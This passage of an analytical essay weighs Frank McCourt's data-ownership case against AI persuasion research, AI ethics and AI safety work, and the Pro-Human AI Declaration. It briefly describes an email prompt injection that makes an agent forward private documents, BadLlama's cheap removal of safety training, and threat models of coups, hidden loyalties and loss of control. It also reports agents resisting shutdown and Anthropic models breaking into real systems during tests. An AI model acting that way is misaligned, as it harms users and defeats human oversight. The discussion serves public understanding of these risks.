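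Some evidence does favour tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that matching ChatGPT's messages to readers' personalities and politics was effective in marketing, political appeals and health campaigns. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 used up to nine personal attributes and did no better than a good generic message. On present evidence, AI persuades people quite well without knowing who they are and a few personal facts add little, so most of the measured effect would remain if everyone owned their data and withheld it.

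But McCourt now worries about AI that has much more context about a person than a handful of facts. *Tailored to you*, from Google DeepMind (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), is the closest test so far. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot either remembered earlier conversations, had a profile from a survey, or had no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on the information it had. Tailoring did affect how much people disclosed and how they received advice. Five days is much less than a year, though, and the chatbots weren't trying to sell anything or win a vote.

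Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a short conversation with an AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that raised signing most, and most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause. The small benefit of tailoring in opinion studies may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Personal data might also matter more for choosing whom to approach than for tailoring messages, since a campaign that knows who already agrees with it can focus on them.

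### OpenClaw and delegation

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act without having to convince someone first. In February 2026, McCourt described this as a shift from AI that interprets information to AI that people empower to act on it, "often with minimal oversight and inadequate alignment safeguards". A user of OpenClaw, his example, might let it read their email, see their calendar and spend their money. If a stranger sends the user an email with hidden instructions, the agent may follow them and forward private documents, and the user may never see the email.

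OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and keeps its memory there, so its users already have much of the control over stored data that McCourt wants for everyone. That control doesn't protect them from such an email. They would also need limits on what the agent may do, records of what it has done, and a chance to approve important actions.

McCourt's argument applies more directly to an agent run by a large company. In the ebook experiment, the chatbot had to persuade people to choose the sponsored book, but a shopping agent could simply buy it. The user would have no argument to resist and perhaps no reason to look at the alternatives. In *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, Radsch (2026) observes that AI agents have no duty of loyalty to their users and wants the law to require them to act in their users' interests. Such a law would address the sponsored purchase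 more directly than a property right in data would.

### From individual influence to democratic failure

McCourt treats AI in its current form as a threat to democracy itself. *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (Digitalist Papers, 2026) argues instead that AI helps both good and bad actors pursue the goals they have always had. A foreign intelligence service can write disinformation in languages its staff don't speak, and a challenger with little money can produce adverts and converse with voters on a scale that once required a rich campaign. Hackenburg's 2025 experiments partly support this view. With extra training, a small, freely available model became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so the big companies have no monopoly on persuasive AI. This weakens McCourt's concern about concentrated control, but makes his fear of bad actors more convincing.

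Bad actors who use AI still have to reach people. Since 2024 OpenAI has reported on influence campaigns that used its models, and it says the ones it disrupted that year gained little genuine engagement. But OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, and it has an interest in reporting campaigns that it stopped.

The laboratory results also shrink outside the laboratory. When Hackenburg's team went back to people five to ten months after their conversations with AI, the effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. (The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.) If a campaign got one voter in twenty to sit through such a conversation, and they all responded as the paid participants did, average agreement with its position across the electorate would rise by about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, and by 0.1 after some months. Agreement isn't the same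 as votes, and the other side could use the same method. Voters can also prepare themselves. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that showing people a short general warning before an AI tried to change their views helped them resist.

This arithmetic is less reassuring for an assistant that people consult every day, because it already has an audience. If its maker gave it a slight political slant, millions of people would encounter the same slant, with no opposing campaign in the conversation. Hackenburg's team notes that the companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to it. The experiment on X shows that a default feed can move opinion in one direction. It is not known whether small effects from a chatbot add up over years of use or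 keep fading, and McCourt's prediction that democracy "won't survive" depends heavily on the answer.

Part of McCourt's case doesn't depend on whether AI can persuade people. He wrote in February that centralised power and mass surveillance are "fundamentally incompatible with democracy", which is an objection to the arrangement itself. People who live under rules they can't inspect or change have lost some self-government, even if the company that makes the rules never changes a vote. Persuasion experiments couldn't refute that objection, but it is a reason to call the arrangement undemocratic, and a country can have many undemocratic institutions, including most workplaces, and still hold free elections.

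## How the argument relates to AI safety and AI ethics

Like McCourt, researchers in AI ethics have for years objected to the power of AI companies, whether or not their products change anyone's vote. These researchers study present harms of AI, such as surveillance, discrimination, exploitation and corporate power. Researchers in AI safety study severe harm from advanced AI, including systems that act against human intentions or escape control. The two groups have often quarrelled. Many on the ethics side think talk of future catastrophe distracts from people whom AI is already harming, and flatters the companies by exaggerating what their products can do. Many on the safety side think the ethicists underestimate how capable the systems will become. McCourt belongs to neither field and now campaigns with people from both.

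| | McCourt | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | Companies steer people with their own data until self-government fails | Companies and governments use AI to watch, sort and underpay people who can't refuse | People lose control of AI, or a few people use it to control everyone else |
| What causes it? | Technology designed to extract personal data | Corporate power over what gets built and for whom | Developers can't reliably control what their systems aim at, and competition hurries them |
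| Who is responsible? | The big platforms | The big companies, and governments that subsidise and hire them | Developers, and governments that let them race |
| What would fix it? | Personal ownership of data, on redesigned technology | Unions, bans on the worst uses, breaking up companies | Research on control, outside testing, limits on the most powerful systems |

### Whittaker and AI Now

In the 2023 CNBC report, Kharpal named Meredith Whittaker and McCourt among those who feel that users have lost control of their data. Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, and she co-founded the AI Now Institute while working at Google. At a TechCrunch conference that September, she called AI a surveillance technology. She said that it needs the data surveillance businesses collect and that using it produces more. Her example was a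 camera that supposedly reads emotions from faces. It might label a passer-by as sad, or as a liar, and the label becomes data about that person whether or not it's true.

McCourt would probably agree with nearly all of that, but his remedy doesn't fit the example well. The passer-by never had this data to give away, and owning a false statement about one's character is of little use to anyone. The passer-by needs the camera removed, or at least a way to dispute the label.

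Signal can't read its users' messages and keeps almost no other records about them, so they have hardly any data to own. Whittaker shares McCourt's belief that better design can protect people, but her design doesn't involve a market. McCourt wants people to have "a stake in the economic value they create online", which assumes that somebody will go on collecting their data and paying for it. In *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive* (2023), Whittaker and Joshua Lund estimated that Signal would need about $50 million a year by 2025, and they asked users for donations.

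The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) is even closer to McCourt's diagnosis. It argues that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in large technology companies, which got their lead by amassing data, computing capacity and money. It would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society than whether ChatGPT is useful. But AI Now is thinking mostly of people who never chose to use the product, and says AI is mainly used "on us, not by us".

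Suppose a man applies for a warehouse job and the employer's software ranks him by comparing him with past employees. He may own his employment history, but he has to hand it over to be considered, and his rank depends heavily on other people's records. If he gets the job, more software may set his shifts and pace. AI Now would start with workplaces like his, which can exist even in a country with free elections. It calls worker organising the clearest path to protection, because unions have already influenced how employers use AI. It also wants bans on the most harmful uses, regulation at every stage of an AI system's life and action to break up concentrated companies. Its plan uses privacy law against automation and market power but leaves out data ownership.

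AI Now is also wary of technical remedies. It wants public innovation "without AI at the center", whereas McCourt likes AI and wants to rebuild it. Some of its scepticism is out of date. It wrote in 2025 that the AI business lacked a consistent revenue stream and had no profitable uses even on the horizon. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. That figure doesn't show that the companies are profitable, but critics can no longer assume the industry will run out of customers.

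AI Now's approach to data markets seems stronger than McCourt's. An individual has little to bargain with, and the people who most need money have the most reason to sell their data. A legal ban or a union contract also protects those who would have sold. McCourt's demand for portability fits AI Now's programme much better, since a dominant company loses some of its power when its customers can leave.

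### Systems with aims of their own

McCourt said in 2023 that generative AI is existing technology under a fancy name. If so, the danger always comes from whoever operates it, but safety researchers also worry about the system itself. Developers shape an AI agent's aims by rewarding behaviour that looks right during training, rather than writing the aims in directly, so the agent may learn an aim that fits the training examples but differs from what they wanted. The difference may not show until the agent meets a situation that training didn't cover. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks might finish them by means its developers would have forbidden, or resist being switched off because it could then no longer finish them.

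In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Giving people ownership of their data wouldn't have prevented this, because the models weren't exploiting anyone's profile. Because the break-ins actually happened, they are also hard to dismiss as the "hypothetical worlds" that AI Now thinks get too much attention.

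McCourt seems to have moved somewhat towards this concern. His February 2026 article criticised AI agents for their "inadequate alignment safeguards". Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable values. The remedies he proposes in the article, however, are still data ownership, open-source systems and democratic governance. A government could require better safeguards, but someone would still have to know how to build them.

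McCourt expects a few companies to rule, while his ally Anthony Aguirre expects even those companies to lose control. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Chase Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), a press release from the institute, links to Aguirre's study *Control Inversion*. Aguirre argues in the study that superintelligent agents, meaning ones far more capable than people, would absorb power rather than grant it to their makers. If he is right, handing the same system to a public body or a data cooperative wouldn't help, because its new owners couldn't control it either.

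### Safety research on concentrated power

Some safety research is much closer to McCourt's concerns. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how humans could lose control without an AI takeover. They argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. These people can protest, strike or refuse orders. As AI takes over more of their work, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and people have fewer ways to make them. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each company that replaces staff with cheaper AI is making an ordinary business decision, and its competitors feel pressure to do the same. Political scientists have described something similar in states that rely on oil revenue and can neglect their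 taxpayers.

McCourt says that citizens are becoming subjects, and in this case that would happen without anyone manipulating them. The argument also suggests that owning their data gives people bargaining power with AI companies only while the companies need it. If developers learn to manage with less human data, a law could still guarantee people a payment, but they could no longer withhold something valuable.

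Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a deliberate seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Overthrowing a government has always required many people's help, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. AI systems could do the work of all these people. The danger grows if developers make the systems loyal to one leader, if somebody hides a secret loyalty in them, or if only a small group can use the most capable ones. Stanger raises a version of this last concern when she objects to Anthropic deciding alone who may use its strongest model. McCourt has worried about the head of a platform lending a politician the power to persuade the public, but a coup of this kind wouldn't require public persuasion.

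An AI system that helps with a coup may be doing exactly what its operator wants. Making AI obedient could therefore increase the danger. Whom the system obeys matters a great deal, and this is close to McCourt's main question. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to set rules against such uses, outsiders to check systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the best models. Giving individuals control of their records would not produce any of these safeguards.

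### Open models

McCourt wants AI systems to be open-source, transparent, and governed by the public sector and civil society. A public library could then run its own copy of a model without sending readers' questions to OpenAI, and no company could alter that copy or take it away. Wider access would also make it harder for one group to keep the best systems to itself.

Some safety researchers see the fact that a published model can't be taken back as a reason not to publish it. When a developer releases a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, anyone can copy them and train the model further. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues describe removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 this way for less than $200. If a company learns that a model on its own servers is helping people make weapons, it can change or withdraw the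 model the same day, but it can't do that with copies on other people's computers. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues concluded in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models may be too risky to release, and suggested other ways to get some of the benefits of openness.

Developers may be able to reduce the risk by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons, and the resulting models resisted substantial attempts to train that knowledge back in. But the models could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

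Whittaker doubts that openness does much to reduce the concentration of power. She, David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that a few companies still control the computing capacity and other resources needed to build and use AI on a large scale. Their view fits the evidence on concentration better than McCourt's hopes do. The library could still gain much from running a modest model of its own, at little risk to anyone. The dispute is about the most capable models, which McCourt's article doesn't distinguish from modest ones.

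### The Declaration and the Coalition

Campaigners from all these camps met in New Orleans in January 2026 and agreed on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute released on 4 March. Its individual endorsers include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Ralph Nader and Whittaker, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists who warn about losing control of AI. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the declaration's 33 principles, which must have made it easier to get such different people to sign.

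Project Liberty Institute, McCourt's policy organisation, signed the Declaration "in strong support of its animating vision". In its note, the institute expressed one reservation, that some of the principles on "liability frameworks and mechanisms for ensuring competitive AI ecosystems" would need "elaboration". It expressed no reservation about prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. That principle comes from the AI safety side and closely follows a statement the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, which Bloomberg covered in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The demands that AI systems have off-switches and that none be designed to replicate themselves or resist shutdown belong to the same tradition.

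The principles against monopolies and industry influence over regulation are closer to AI ethics. So are those on developers' legal liability, though many safety researchers also want developers to be liable. The principles on family bonds and childhood reflect the concerns of the religious and parents' groups that signed.

The Declaration gives less space to McCourt's own programme. It calls for people to have power over their personal data, with rights to see, correct and delete it. It doesn't mention owning, selling or moving data, so it resembles European privacy law more than McCourt's property right. The right to delete extends to "derived inferences", the conclusions a company draws from someone's data, which would include the label from Whittaker's emotion-reading camera. Another principle requires AI to meet the duties of professions such as medicine, law and finance when it does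 their work, but this probably wouldn't cover an agent that does someone's shopping.

The alliance became more formal on 15 September 2026, when Project Liberty announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). McCourt and Aguirre are two of its five co-founders, and Tomicah Tillemann, previously president of Project Liberty Institute, is its chief executive. Their organisations sit on the steering committee with Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, and two other groups. The coalition is partly strategic for Project Liberty, which lists building a broad movement as one of its three approaches, alongside technology and policy.

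McCourt's influence is easier to see in the Pro-Human AI Coalition than in the Declaration. The coalition objects that a handful of corporations are deciding "who owns our memories and data" and who captures the resulting value. It plans to design a set of AI technologies that is "safe, open, and fair", a phrase that doesn't settle the dispute over open models. It will also coordinate policy, test campaign messages, encourage demand for better AI products and work with countries other than the United States and China. Its published aims don't repeat the call to prohibit superintelligence.

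Other safety campaigners are more direct. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition that the Center for AI Safety will deliver to lawmakers, asks for a global slowdown through international agreements. Its warnings about surveillance, deepfakes and children growing up with "algorithms no parent chose" are similar to McCourt's. The AI Now Institute isn't among the organisations that endorsed the Declaration. In 2025 it helped launch a different alliance, behind a People's AI Action Plan meant to counter President Trump's AI policy.

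McCourt and his safety allies can campaign together for outside audits and legal liability for some time without settling their differences. They would find it harder to agree on a bill that restricted the release of very capable open models.

### Would restraint hand AI to China?

Opponents of regulation often argue that any restraint would let China win the AI race. McCourt answered in February, "We won't beat China by becoming China." Semafor reported that in April he called the choice a false binary. He said that centralised surveillance technology works extremely well in China, where people are used to it, but that democracy wouldn't survive it. He doesn't want to stop work on AI, only to direct it towards what society cares about. AI Now is more suspicious of the objection, and says the industry uses the idea of an arms race to win public support and avoid scrutiny.

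McCourt's reply is a good answer to the claim that the United States must accept mass surveillance to keep up. The leading American models rely little on advertising profiles, so stricter limits on profiling probably wouldn't hurt their developers much. But a country could reject surveillance completely and still fall behind in military or scientific uses of AI because it spent longer on safety reviews. A poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with the Declaration, found that they preferred human control to speed by eight to one. That result is useful to a politician who wants to regulate, but it doesn't affect what the Chinese government does.

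Another reply, from Aguirre's work, is that nobody gains by being first to build something they can't control. That would be a good reason for both countries to stop if both believed it and each could check that the other had stopped. The international agreements that Team Human wants are therefore close to essential for a ban on superintelligence. The Coalition's work with other countries might add pressure, but it couldn't replace an agreement between the US and China.

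McCourt wants open systems that embed "Western values", but a further difficulty is that a leading open model may be Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Sebastian Raschka notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, led the open-weight models on one independent index in December 2026. An American library could run it on its own computers without sending anything to China. Its readers might have more privacy than with a closed American service, but they would be using a model that a Chinese company had trained.

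### Safety before release

McCourt's comparison of AI with an airport draws on his family's business of building airports and highways. He told the Washington audience that a company can't release something to a billion or two billion people and only then turn to trust and safety. The Declaration similarly calls for chatbots to be tested before release, as drugs are, for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts. This advice comes late for today's chatbots, which already have more than a billion users. It is more useful for agents, because many people haven't yet given them access to their email or bank accounts.

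The airport comparison is a good argument against treating safety as an afterthought, but it makes the problem sound more familiar than it is. An engineer can calculate the load on a terminal roof before anyone builds it. AI developers can't calculate how a new model will behave, so they train it and then test it, and the tests can miss problems or, as Anthropic found, cause harm themselves. Airports are safe partly because regulators can close them. McCourt emphasizes design and gives this power less attention than the Declaration does, which calls for independent bodies with the authority to prohibit a system.

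Aviation engineers have also learned much from crashes. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, passed its tests and entered service in 1952. Two broke up in the air in early 1954, and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue by repeatedly pressurising a fuselage in a tank of water. Their findings made later aircraft safer. AI companies can learn in the same way when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, and it would help them if people could find out why a system caused harm, as the Declaration demands. Researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone would be able to investigate after a superintelligent system caused a disaster.
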